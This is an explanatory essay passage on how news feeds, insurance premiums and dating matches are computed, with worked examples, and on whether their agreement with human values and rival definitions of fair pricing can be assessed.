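# Algorithms that select news, price insurance and recommend people, and whether their agreement with human values can be assessed

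## How feeds, premiums and matches are computed

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items or people to show to a particular user. Social media companies use recommender systems to fill news feeds, video services to choose the next clip, and dating apps to pick the next profile. Insurers use a statistically similar method to set premiums, predicting how much a customer's claims will cost from what they know about that customer. Each of these systems uses a record of past behavior to estimate only one or a few quantities (the chance of a click, the cost of a year's claims, the chance that two strangers will like each other) and turns the estimates into an order or a price.

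Choosing what an algorithm predicts and how to use the prediction already involves values. Two feeds could use the same data and the same kind of model but show people quite different posts if one ranked posts by the chance of a reply and the other by the chance that the reader would later call the post worth the time. Assessing whether such a system agrees with human values therefore starts with finding out what it predicts, what its owner maximizes, and who chose that goal.

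### Feeds

A large platform may hold billions of posts it could show a user at any moment. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group from universities, industry and civil society, describes four stages that cut this number down. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation quickly and crudely picks out posts that might interest the user. Ranking gives each candidate a score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for secondary reasons, such as keeping one prolific author from filling the screen.

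According to the code published by X (2026), the "For You" feed draws its candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts elsewhere that a model retrieves by similarity. The retrieval model represents the user and each post as lists of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the lists had only two entries, one for humor and one for information, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.75 with a post at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.27 with a post at (0.2, 0.9), so the model would pick the funny post. Real systems use hundreds of entries or more, and nobody labels them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that a computer finds the numbers by searching for the values that best reproduce the record of who reacted to what.

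The ranking stage uses the same record, and its model in effect estimates how similar users reacted to similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves data on more than half a million videos. Companies can also sort people by traits they never asked about. Some years ago, Netflix users complained that the service seemed to choose film thumbnails by the viewer's race. Netflix replied that it does not ask users their race. Narayanan considers the two compatible, because viewing history reflects race closely enough to serve as a proxy for it.

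What happens next is engagement ranking: ordering posts by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. For every candidate post, X's model estimates the chances of fifteen actions, from a like or a reply to a block or a report. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that this user would probably report ranks lower. An invented example with two posts and two reactions shows how the weights affect ranking.

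| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, A leads. B overtakes A when the reply weight passes 1.5, and at a weight of 10 B's score is more than twice A's. If the model also predicts a 0.01 chance of a report for B and none for A, and reports have a weight of −50, B's score drops to 0.14 and A leads again. The user and the predictions for likes and replies are the same in every case. A more accurate model would not help choose between these orders, because they depend on weights that people at the company chose.

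Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as replying. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the code that X released in August 2026, explains that a reply weight ten times the like weight therefore does not make one reply worth ten likes. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the order at all. The August release included the actual weights, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Slashdot. One user, Mick, concludes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X has continued to change them.

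Engineers have automated more and more of the ranking process, but staff still decide how much each kind of behavior counts. Around 2010, according to Narayanan, Facebook ranked posts by a hand-written formula called EdgeRank. It combined an affinity score between viewer and poster with a weight for the type of item (photos above text, for instance) and marked down older items. Machine learning soon replaced EdgeRank. In 2018 Facebook added a metric called "meaningful social interactions" to the machine learning system. A model predicted the chance of each reaction, but staff still set the weights on the reactions by hand. X says it has gone further and dropped every hand-engineered feature, but it still multiplies the predictions by weights. Moehring and colleagues describe another design, in which a neural network (a model that learns patterns from examples) produces the whole score. Staff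 first write rules that assign a value to each kind of past behavior, and the network is trained with those values as labels.

Executives presumably don't care about replies for their own sake. Narayanan explains that a company's larger goals, such as revenue or users who stay for years, don't help it decide which post to show one person right now, whereas it can measure clicks and replies on every post within moments. Engagement is a proxy for those goals, and the choice of proxy matters a lot. YouTube optimized for clicks until 2012, but misleading and sexualized thumbnails became ubiquitous, and the company switched to expected watch time. Proxies can also go wrong over time. Facebook found that showing people more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

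A proxy of this kind depends on an assumption about what people want. Revealed preferences are inferred from a person's choices or clicks, while stated preferences are what the person says when asked. Platforms rely on clicks partly because they have so many of them. In 2016, YouTube's researchers gave the same reason for training on completed videos rather than on surveys and thumbs-up buttons. Moehring and colleagues add that signals differ in how deliberate they are and how easy they are to interpret. People comment on posts they love and on posts they hate, so post B's 0.06 would be the same whether the replies were thanks or insults. The group expects that relying more on deliberate and stated signals would bring feeds closer to what users aspire to, but this prediction needs to be tested in experiments.

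The companies set the goal, and most of them sell advertising. The longer people stay on a platform, the more advertisements they see and the more data the company has for targeting later ones. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes feeds as "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second." Narayanan partly agrees but thinks money is not the whole explanation. Bad press has hurt the platforms, and some of their staff have tried to do better. But they usually test a change to the algorithm on a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, and this method cannot detect harm that falls on a whole society, including the comparison group. If Narayanan is right, even a well-intentioned company would have trouble detecting some of its feed's effects.

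Feed algorithms are poor at predicting engagement with any single post. By Narayanan's account, users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 in 100 on TikTok. The predictions have their influence in aggregate, over millions of users and posts. A feed that doesn't use them still reflects values. Newest-first is also a ranking rule, and it favors whoever posts most often, which is why Moehring and colleagues think it rewards behavior close to spam.

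### Premiums

An insurer's central prediction is expected loss, the average claims cost predicted for a customer, before expenses and profit. Actuaries usually calculate it by multiplying how often similar customers make a claim by the average cost of a claim. If drivers in a group each claim once in twenty years on average, and the average claim is $8,000, the expected loss is 0.05 × $8,000 = $400 per driver a year. This is an average for the group. In a given year, most of the drivers make no claim and about one in twenty makes a claim costing thousands, so the prediction can be exactly right for the group even if no individual driver's claims cost $400.

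If the insurer charges each of these drivers $600, it pays out two thirds of its premiums in claims. That fraction is the loss ratio, and the other third covers commissions, claims handling, overheads and profit. The ratio matters for any outside check on prices because a group of customers with a much lower loss ratio than another is paying more for each dollar of claims.

To get from an average to an individual price, insurers use rating factors: characteristics of a customer, vehicle, home or policy that raise or lower a premium. The auditing firm ORCAA sets out the arithmetic in *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), a study of rate plans that insurers filed in Illinois. (ORCAA worked from tables supplied by the Illinois Secretary of State, who is campaigning against several of the factors.) The insurer takes one type of coverage on one vehicle, starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a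 factor for each characteristic. It then adds up the coverages and the vehicles. Suppose the base rate is $600 and a driver has a factor of 1.2 for the neighborhood, 1.5 for credit history and 0.9 for careful driving as recorded by a phone app:

$600 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 0.9 = $972

The running total goes from $600 to $720, then to $1,080, then back to $972.

The base rate is only a reference point. In ORCAA's invented example, the base is a driver with one past accident, whose factor is 1.0. A driver with none gets 0.8 and a driver with three or more gets 1.8. The relative price for two customers depends on the ratio between their factors, here 1.8 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25, so the driver with three or more accidents pays 2.25 times as much as the driver with none for the same coverage. Because the factors are multiplied, the credit factor of 1.5 would add $300 to a premium of $600, but it adds $360 to one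 that the neighborhood factor has already raised to $720. Several unfavorable factors together therefore raise a premium by more than the sum of their separate surcharges.

Actuaries commonly estimate the factors jointly, using a regression in which the logarithm of expected loss is a sum of terms, one for each characteristic. (Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition.) Joint estimation helps avoid charging twice for the same accidents. If young drivers in the data also tend to own older cars, separately estimated age and car factors would each include some of the other's effect. But the regression finds characteristics associated with claims, whether or not those characteristics cause them.

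People object most to the use of credit history. A credit-based insurance score combines items from a person's credit report, such as missed payments, outstanding debt and the length of the credit history, to predict insurance claims, whereas an ordinary credit score predicts failure to repay. ORCAA found that customers of one Illinois insurer in the worst credit category pay 2.77 times as much for bodily injury coverage as those in the best. ORCAA also reprints testimony from a 41-year-old from Waukegan whose credit score fell from about 826 to 496 before he went bankrupt in 2020, and who reports that he has never had an accident or a driving conviction. "I am the same person," he told officials, "and my driving has not changed." An actuary could accept all of this and still use credit history, because the prediction concerns the average cost of everyone with a similar score.

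Driving data from cars, known as telematics, comes closer to what this driver asked for. A plug-in device, the car or a phone app records things like mileage, speed, hard braking and the time of day, and the insurer uses the record to set a discount or surcharge. The customer can change the price by driving differently. But drivers have less choice over some of the inputs than it seems. A nurse on night shifts has to drive at night, and the insurer will charge more for it if its model associates driving after midnight with more claims per mile.

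Price optimization predicts something else altogether: how much a customer will put up with. In the plain version, the insurer estimates the chance that the customer renews at each possible price, and picks the price with the largest expected margin:

expected margin = (price − cost of covering the customer) × chance of renewal at that price

Two invented customers each cost an insurer $500 to cover, expenses included. The first compares quotes every year and has a 0.9 chance of renewing at $600 but only 0.4 at $700. The expected margins are $90 and $80, so the insurer charges $600. The second rarely shops around and has a 0.95 chance of renewing at $600 and 0.9 at $700. The expected margins are $95 and $180, so the insurer charges $700. The second customer pays $100 more for the same risk because they are less likely to switch insurers. Someone who saw only the two bills could not tell whether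 the difference came from this or from predicted claims.

More people help set the goal in insurance than the goal of a feed. Actuaries and managers choose the pricing factors, but legislatures and regulators can prohibit some of them, and in Illinois insurers report the factors they use to the state's Department of Insurance when they file their rate plans. People still disagree about whether matching expected loss makes a premium fair.

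### Friends and partners

The simplest friend-suggestion software counts shared contacts. If Ana has eight friends in common with Ben and two with Carla, it suggests Ben first. The rule works because people with many friends in common have often met already. A common refinement gives less weight to a shared contact who is connected to thousands of people, since any two of those people may well not know each other. Commercial systems use many more signals. Facebook once told Gizmodo that it used over 100 to suggest friends, and that mutual friends were the most common reason for a suggestion. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (2024) describes several machine learning models working together on signals that change frequently.

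A suggested person, unlike a suggested video, can turn the user down. Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* predicts the chance that the user will follow a suggested account and see content from it, and also the chance that the user will follow the account and be followed back. A celebrity would score very well on the first prediction, but an old classmate would probably score much higher than the celebrity on the second.

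Reciprocal recommendation builds on the second kind of prediction: it recommends one person to another on the prediction that both will be interested. Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno (2025), in *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching*, count a recommendation as successful only when both people accept it. If the two decisions are independent, the chance of success is a product:

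chance of a match = P(user likes candidate) × P(candidate likes user)

If a dating service ranks candidates by multiplying the chance that the user will like them by the chance that they will like the user back, a candidate with chances of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.06. A second candidate, with chances of 0.3 and 0.4, scores 0.12 and ranks higher, although the user is more likely to like the first. Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system*, a public description of its own dating service, describes software that orders profiles by predicting "who you might like the most." With the same probabilities, that goal would put the first candidate on top. Both orders are defensible, and people who receive unwanted approaches might well prefer ranking by the product.

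On a real service, the chance of a match also depends on where each person appears in the other's list. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, assume that users look less often at profiles further down. One rule they mention sets the chance of looking at position *k* to 1/*k*. Under that rule, if the platform shows the user third on the second candidate's list, the candidate's 0.4 falls to about 0.13 and the chance of a match falls from 0.12 to 0.04. That is below the favorite's 0.06, assuming the favorite sees the user in first place. Because the chances to be seen are limited, a platform cannot work out the best list for one person without deciding what to show everyone else.

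A dating platform then needs a rule for allocating recommendations among its users. Tomita and Yokoyama take the platform's main aim to be the largest total number of matches, and they show that pursuing it alone leaves some users far worse placed than others. Their alternative maximizes products of users' expected matches instead of the sum. Suppose one set of lists gives two users 9 and 1 expected matches, and another gives them 5 and 4. The first set has the higher sum, 10 to 9, but the second has the higher product, 20 to 9, because a value near zero pulls the product down. In their computer experiments, which included data from a Japanese dating platform, almost no user under the product rule would have been better off with somebody else's exposure, and the number of matches stayed competitive. These results don't oblige anyone to accept the product rule, but the rule does show that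 making as many matches as possible is one goal among several.

A service's past recommendations also affect its probability estimates, because it learns about a pair only if it has shown one person to the other, and it has mostly shown popular people. Kawamura and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which the service collects more data on popular people, the next model rates them with more confidence, and the service shows them again. To correct for this, they weight each recorded pair by the inverse of its chance of having been shown, so a pair with a 0.5 chance counts twice and a pair with a 0.01 chance counts a hundred times. On simulated data, their measure of how many less popular users the recommendations reach rose from 0.504 to 0.763. The correction needs good estimates of those chances, and it cannot help with pairs that the service never shows.

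### What alignment means for systems like these

For a feed, a premium or a list of matches, alignment with human values means that what the system actually promotes agrees with a stated set of values held by stated people. The definition refers to what the system actually promotes because companies describe their goals in general terms. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* states that the software orders posts by predicting what the user will find "most valuable and relevant." Moehring and colleagues, drawing on Meta's own disclosures, list predictions of taps, watching and other responses. These responses may largely match what users find valuable and relevant, but finding out would require examining what the feed promotes.

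Any assessment of whether these algorithms agree with human values has to answer three questions, and the first is whose values count. The dating app's user wants to see the favorite, who probably doesn't want to hear from the user. The driver from Waukegan wants the insurer to ignore his credit history when it sets his premium, but if it still has to collect the same total, other drivers will pay the difference.

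Moehring and colleagues would judge feeds by users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations." Click logs measure these poorly, and surveys measure them only for the people who respond. Claims data can show whether a premium predicts costs, but not whether predicted cost is what people should pay.

Who should judge whether these algorithms agree with human values is an open question. The company has the logs, the weights and the results of its own experiments, but it also has a financial interest in the outcome. Regulators, researchers and users have less at stake in the company's profits, but they usually see only what it files, publishes or shows on screen.

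## Whether human values can serve as a yardstick

Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, but what people choose is not always what they want. A guest at a party can empty a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a mathematical model of a platform that aims only to make its users happy. The platform still goes wrong because it can observe only how long they stay.

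### When more use means less benefit

The model divides the user into an impulsive side, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective side, which decides whether to open the app and would like to leave after seeing enough. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight to the next one. The reflective side can end the session only when an item lacks this appeal.

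Four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side, as long as that side still wants more.
- *W* is what the user could gain by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness."

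A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is still getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective side has had enough but the impulsive side keeps scrolling. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each item costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Adding the phases gives two formulas:

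average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher *p* makes sessions longer and the user worse off. A user who expects a negative benefit doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the first phase lasts five items and brings a benefit of 10. The table shows what happens as the feed becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

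| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A company that tried these versions in turn would see sessions nearly triple in length and then lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the user's departure to an addict going "cold turkey." They prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

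Sessions also lengthen when a feed improves. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the user views ten items instead of five and the benefit doubles to 20. The company cannot tell from session length alone which kind of change it has made. Removing everything that appeals to impulse would not help either, because moreish posts may also be better. If value increases with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, the benefit rises from 10 to about 11.5 as *p* goes from 0 to about 0.55, and then falls.

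Engagement can be a poor measure of benefit even when people aren't acting on impulse, if a feed takes longer than necessary to give them what they came for. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a reasonable proxy for benefit if nothing on the platform strongly tempts people to keep consuming it and all of it has roughly equal value.

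These are proofs about an imagined user who can foresee the average benefit of a visit and never forms a habit. They show that long sessions can have low benefit, but not how often this happens. The model also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. Many people would agree, but this is a moral premise that data cannot establish.

The choice of measure can decide which of two feeds a company keeps. Suppose a user spends 60 minutes on feed A and would, on reflection, endorse 20 of them, while the same user would spend 30 minutes on feed B and endorse 25. Feed A has more viewing time, but feed B has more endorsed time. B also has only 5 unwanted minutes to A's 40, so it is better however little weight unwanted time is given. If the user had endorsed 28 minutes of feed A, B would be better only if an unwanted minute did more than a ninth as much harm as an endorsed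 minute did good. Even a company that knew exactly what its users endorsed would have to choose how to weigh unwanted minutes against endorsed ones.

### Whether to trust what people say instead

Endorsement has its own problems, because people's stated wishes can be aspirational. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, warn that people tend to give survey answers that others would approve of, and that the wording of a question can change the result. The paper's 21 authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify as well as academics. If a nurse says in a survey that she wants documentaries, but watches cooking clips after a twelve-hour shift, her viewing may reflect what she wants better than her answer does. Similarly, the user of feed A may have enjoyed the 40 minutes and disowned half of them only because they felt obliged to.

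A platform that follows users' stated wishes over their clicks can also be accused of paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Stray and colleagues describe a difficult case in which a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos harm such people. They ask whether the platform may withhold the videos from a user who wants to see them, and whether it is perhaps obliged to.

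The charge has less force when the user has asked for help. A guest who asks the host to move the chips can't complain when the host does so, and neither can a user who gets a reminder to take a break after switching it on. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if more users switch on such reminders while a company is optimizing for engagement, the company can infer that it is gaining minutes in a way that makes them worse off. But Stray and colleagues report that most people never use the controls that platforms offer. For these people, the company's default settings determine what they see. Stray and colleagues also cite an experiment in which users were more satisfied when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects.

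A company cannot avoid the problem by ranking on clicks, since this favors what users do on impulse over what they would choose on reflection. Still, moving a dieting video down a feed is much less intrusive than hiding it from someone who searches for it.

A third suggestion is to track whether people come back. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a visit is better evidence of benefit than another minute of scrolling. A second user, who is like the one in the table but has better alternatives to the app (W = 2), stays away once *p* passes 0.71, whereas the first keeps coming until *p* reaches 0.91. A company that counted visitors as well as minutes would see some people leave while the others stayed longer, and could take this as a warning.

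Return visits are an imprecise signal, though, because a visit shows that the user expects to gain something but not how much. At p = 0.9, the first user still opens the app for a benefit of 1, when 10 was possible. People also return out of habit or because all their friends use the same app. The signal is also slow, since Stray and colleagues note that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender system.

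Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies use their few survey answers to learn when they can trust their plentiful engagement data. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, for example, the content is probably valuable but hard to resist, and the company could help people stop. This seems a better use of surveys than replacing clicks with them. Stray and colleagues report that many companies already train models to predict how each user would answer a survey question, but caution that the companies must keep checking these predictions against real answers.

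### Preferences that the system helped to form

Clicks, survey answers and return visits all show what a person wants now, but the system being tested may have helped shape those wants.

Suppose a new user mostly wants local news. The feed shows mostly celebrity gossip, because gossip gets more clicks, and after a year the user sincerely says they want gossip. The feed is excellent if judged by the user's present wishes but poor if judged by last year's. A feed that had changed the user's tastes would score as high on a satisfaction survey as one that had learned them.

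The earlier preferences aren't automatically a better standard. A music service that leads a listener from pop to jazz changes the listener's taste, and the listener may well be grateful. How the change came about seems to matter more: whether the person had alternatives, knew about the influence, and would accept it after learning how it worked. Stray and colleagues use "manipulation" for unwanted changes in attitude or behavior, including unintended ones, but this definition is hard to apply to the user who now loves gossip and doesn't regard the change as unwanted. They also point out that people may ask for little because they have learned to expect little.

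Researchers are uncertain how often feeds change tastes in this way. Stray and colleagues cite several computer simulations in which users pick a topic, the system narrows its recommendations to match, and the users' tastes then narrow further. But the evidence from real platforms is mixed. The best way to find out is to give similar people different feeds at random, as researchers have done on X, and see whether their preferences diverge and stay apart. Such an experiment can show that a feed changed what people want, but someone must still judge whether the change was for the better.

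### Racial preferences in dating

Dating is the hardest case for the idea that a matching service should simply give people what they want, because some users want partners of only one race, and the people they exclude also have interests at stake.

The argument for leaving racial preferences in dating alone starts from the idea that nobody owes anybody a date, and that a relationship entered out of duty would be worth little to either person. Solon Barocas, who studies information science at Cornell, explained in a talk recorded in Mechanism Design for Social Good's *Bias and Diversity I* (2017) that separate American laws cover discrimination in housing, employment, credit, insurance and public accommodation, but none covers dating. People also have different reasons for their racial preferences. Ma and Gajos (2022), in *Not Just a Preference*, observe that some Black people prefer Black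 partners because they want to avoid racism from others. It would be perverse to frustrate that preference in the name of equality.

Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Desire*, also want users to decide for themselves, but they object to how the software shapes those decisions. Platforms hesitate to interfere with intimate choices, and a passage quoted in Global Dating Insights' *From Academia* attributes this to the "fundamental misapprehension" that desires exist independently of a platform's design and the surrounding culture. A filter that lists race next to age and distance presents it as an ordinary criterion, and the people it excludes never appear on the screen. "Serendipity is lost when people are able to filter other people out," Jevan Hutson says in an article by Lefkowitz (2018).

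A company might reply that it is only serving its customers' tastes. Barocas pointed out that discrimination law rejected this excuse early on, when shopkeepers argued that they would lose customers if they didn't discriminate. The comparison is imperfect, because choosing a partner is more personal than choosing a shop, but it shows that a business can be responsible for serving other people's prejudices.

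Rankings can also apply some users' preferences to others. *Dating Through the Filters* (Nader, 2021) traces this problem to collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from those of similar people and is also used in feeds. On a dating service where most users favor their own race, this method will send mostly same-race profiles to a newcomer who has no such preference. Ma and Gajos cite a report that the dating service Coffee Meets Bagel did this even to users who had said they had no preference about ethnicity. The two arguments agree in this case, because the service was both reproducing racial separation and overriding its users' stated wishes.

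Ma and Gajos also tested whether screen layout affects whom people choose. They analyzed the choices of 1,907 volunteers on a simulated dating site. Each volunteer judged fifteen invented profiles (five Asian, five Black and five White) with computer-generated faces that other people had rated about equally attractive. The main results cover the 1,338 participants who said afterwards that race had not been an important factor.

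Some of these participants used an ordinary swipe screen, which shows the photograph first. Offered a Black and a White profile that fitted their stated wishes equally well, they chose only the White one 25% of the time and only the Black one 15% of the time. Other participants saw the person's answers to questions they cared about before the name and photograph, and their choices were less biased, by a very small but statistically significant amount. On a scale from −1 (always choosing only the Black profile) to 1 (always choosing only the White one), their average was 0.012, compared with 0.043 for the ordinary screen. The percentages imply about 0.10 for the ordinary screen, so the figures are not quite consistent. A version that put the photograph last and also let people revise their choice after seeing a match score did not reduce the bias, which is a reason for caution about the main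 finding.

This experiment weakens the claim that a swipe screen neutrally records users' desires. If similar people choose differently on two layouts, a company cannot present the choices made on one of them as simply what its users want. The experiment does not show that the layout changed anyone's desires. Its participants were also not choosing real partners, and some may have denied caring about race out of politeness.

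The design implications depend on who is making the decision. Users should stay free to decline anyone, for any reason or none. A ranking that infers a racial preference from other people's behavior is much harder to defend, and a service can stop making such inferences without taking any decision away from the user. Filters fall in between, because the user has asked for them. Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, pledged to remove its race filter after months of Black Lives Matter protests. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021) notes that without filters, people can find it harder to meet the partners they want. Some of those people would be members of minorities who are looking for each other.

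Hiding information can also backfire. Karen Levy, who worked with Barocas, cited rules that removed questions about criminal records from job application forms. Some employers then used race as a stand-in for a record, and people of color fared worse. Hutson (2019), in *What dating apps are doing to fight bias*, prefers changes that widen access without limiting choice, such as Tinder's longer list of gender options or a badge on the app DaddyHunt for users who are open to dating someone of any HIV status. These changes are easy to support, but they don't resolve the dispute over race filters.

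### Whether anyone can assess alignment

One answer is that alignment can be measured once somebody declares a standard. In Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil gives the example of a family dinner, which she counts as a success if her children eat their vegetables. Her children would define success differently, and years of dinners planned to their definition would look very different. She also keeps ramen noodles and sprinkles off the ingredient list. Anyone at the table can check whether the vegetables are gone, but O'Neil chose both the test and the ingredients. She concludes that no algorithm is morally neutral.

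Stray and colleagues describe how a company might turn a vaguer value into a test. Suppose it wants its news feed to offer constructive political disagreement. It describes in writing what this means, asks people to rate sets of articles against the description, and trains a model to predict their ratings. It then adds the model to the ranking, tries the new version on a small group of users, and keeps checking whether the model's predictions still match people's ratings.

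Each step can go wrong. If a company measures satisfaction by reading time, and older people read more slowly, it will overestimate their satisfaction. A measure may also lose its meaning once people work toward it, as test scores do when teachers teach to the test. Researchers can look for these measurement problems, for example by comparing one measure with another or checking whether different raters agree.

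The more serious weakness is that a company can declare a standard it already meets. A dating service could say it aims to make as many matches as possible, pass its own test, and keep sending same-race profiles to people who never asked for them. The test would show that the service does what its owner intended, but the people affected could still object to that goal.

Some people therefore think that only the procedure for choosing the standard can be judged. O'Neil wants data scientists to translate ethical decisions into code rather than make those decisions themselves, and wants everyone to take part in discussing what the rules should be. Stray and colleagues describe a small-scale case in which an organization had to match surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and local food banks, and representatives of the groups involved helped define how the software would rank the options.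 They also argue that two measures that track an outcome equally well may not be interchangeable, because people may accept only one as legitimate.

A procedure is not enough on its own, however. Somebody has to decide who takes part, what they vote on and which rights no vote can remove, so there is "no entirely bottom-up or value-neutral method of ethics," as Stray and colleagues put it. Suppose 100 users of a dating service vote 70 to 30 to keep a race filter, and most of the 30 are people whom the filter hides. Although everyone had a vote and the count was honest, the 30 still have a complaint about the result. Even if they accepted it, someone would still have to measure whether the software did what the voters had decided.

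The most skeptical view is that "human values" are too divided to test anything against. Stray and colleagues don't hold this view, but they supply some evidence for it. They define values as what people "consider important in life," and drew their list from four earlier compilations and the opinions of about 40 people at organizations concerned with AI. They don't claim the list is universal, and its items conflict. More free expression can leave other users feeling threatened. Privacy counts against inferring that someone has a disease, even when an early warning would help. Any single score for agreement with human values would have to weight each value, and people disagree about the weights at least as much as about the list.

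This is a good objection to any company that claims its feed reflects human values in general. It has less force against a narrower claim about particular values and particular people. An outsider with the right records could check whether users who state no racial preference receive mostly same-race profiles, and people who disagree about race filters could accept the result. Some feeds can also be compared without agreeing on weights. Feed B, with its 25 endorsed minutes and 5 wasted ones, beats feed A for anyone who wants more endorsed minutes and fewer wasted ones, whatever weight they give each. Only someone who gains from the viewing time itself, such as an advertiser, has a reason to prefer A. Most real choices are probably closer to the version with 28 endorsed minutes, where the answer depends on a weight that somebody has to choose and defend.

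## Rival definitions of a fair insurance premium

Actuaries have written several definitions of a fair premium as formulas, and the formulas conflict. A pension example from Mary Hardy's lecture slides, *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2023), shows why. The fictional Tom and Jane have had identical careers and retire at 65 with $1 million each. Both spend the money on an income for life, but Tom gets $6,500 a month and Jane gets $5,000. Hardy asks, "Is that fair?" Women live longer on average, so Jane will probably draw her pension for more years. Ignoring interest, Tom gets his million back in just under 13 years and Jane in almost 17.

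The two offers follow actuarial fairness, the principle that each customer's premium should match their expected loss. The opposing principle, solidarity, is that people should share some risks even though they don't face them equally. As Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) explain in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, prices that match risk discourage low-cost customers from leaving and give people a reason to prevent losses. Solidarity keeps insurance affordable for people who face high risks through no fault of their own, but others have to pay more than their expected loss. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite suggests that most of the public accepts some subsidy between customers as long as prices broadly reflect risk.

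Actuarial fairness also doesn't determine a single premium, because a customer's expected loss depends on what the insurer takes into account. Suppose Jane is a 65-year-old smoker. Her expected lifespan is higher if the insurer considers her sex as well as her age, and lower again if it also considers her smoking. All three estimates can be correct averages. An insurer that could foresee every claim would charge each customer the exact cost of their own claims, which would no longer be insurance.

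### Five definitions and one example

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Half belong to a low-cost group whose claims average $400 a head each year, and half to a high-cost group whose claims average $800. Group membership is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or policy restricts different treatment. The customers live in two areas of 500 people each. In North, 80% belong to the low-cost group and 20% to the high-cost group, and in South the shares are reversed. Where people live has no effect of its own on their claims. Leaving out expenses and profit, the insurer has to collect an average of $600 a head each year.

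Write Y for a customer's claims, D for the protected attribute, X for the variables the insurer may use (here only the area) and π for the premium. E[π | D = a] means the average premium in group a. Five definitions of fairness are then:

- Ignoring the protected attribute: the insurer calculates the premium from X alone, so π = π(X).
- Demographic parity: the groups pay the same on average, so E[π | D = a] = E[π | D = b]. A stricter version requires the whole spread of premiums to match.
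- Conditional demographic parity: the groups pay the same on average among people with the same accepted risk factors F, so E[π | F = f, D = a] = E[π | F = f, D = b].
- Absence of proxy discrimination: no permitted variable stands in for the protected attribute. The premium for a given X therefore stays the same if only the association between X and D changes.
- Equal loss ratios: claims are the same fraction of premiums in each group, so E[Y | D = a] / E[π | D = a] = E[Y | D = b] / E[π | D = b].

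If the insurer ignores group and prices by area, it charges 0.8 × $400 + 0.2 × $800 = $480 in North and $720 in South. Most low-cost customers live in North, so their group pays an average of 0.8 × $480 + 0.2 × $720 = $528, while the high-cost group pays an average of $672.

These prices satisfy the definition that requires ignoring group, but they miss demographic parity by $144. They meet conditional demographic parity if area is an accepted factor, because neighbors pay the same. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, point out that the conditional test becomes ordinary demographic parity if no factors are accepted, and a requirement to ignore group if every permitted variable is accepted. Whoever chooses the accepted factors therefore has a lot of control over the result.

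The area prices also involve proxy discrimination. If people moved until both areas were half and half, each area would cost $600 a head, and the insurer would raise the premium in North by $120 although nobody's claims had changed. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, define the absence of proxy discrimination by this kind of comparison between portfolios. (A portfolio is the set of customers an insurer covers.)

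Both groups have grounds for complaint. The high-cost group pays more on average, partly because the insurer uses addresses to infer group membership. But the low-cost group gets less back relative to its premiums, with a loss ratio of 400/528 = 0.76, against 800/672 = 1.19 for the high-cost group.

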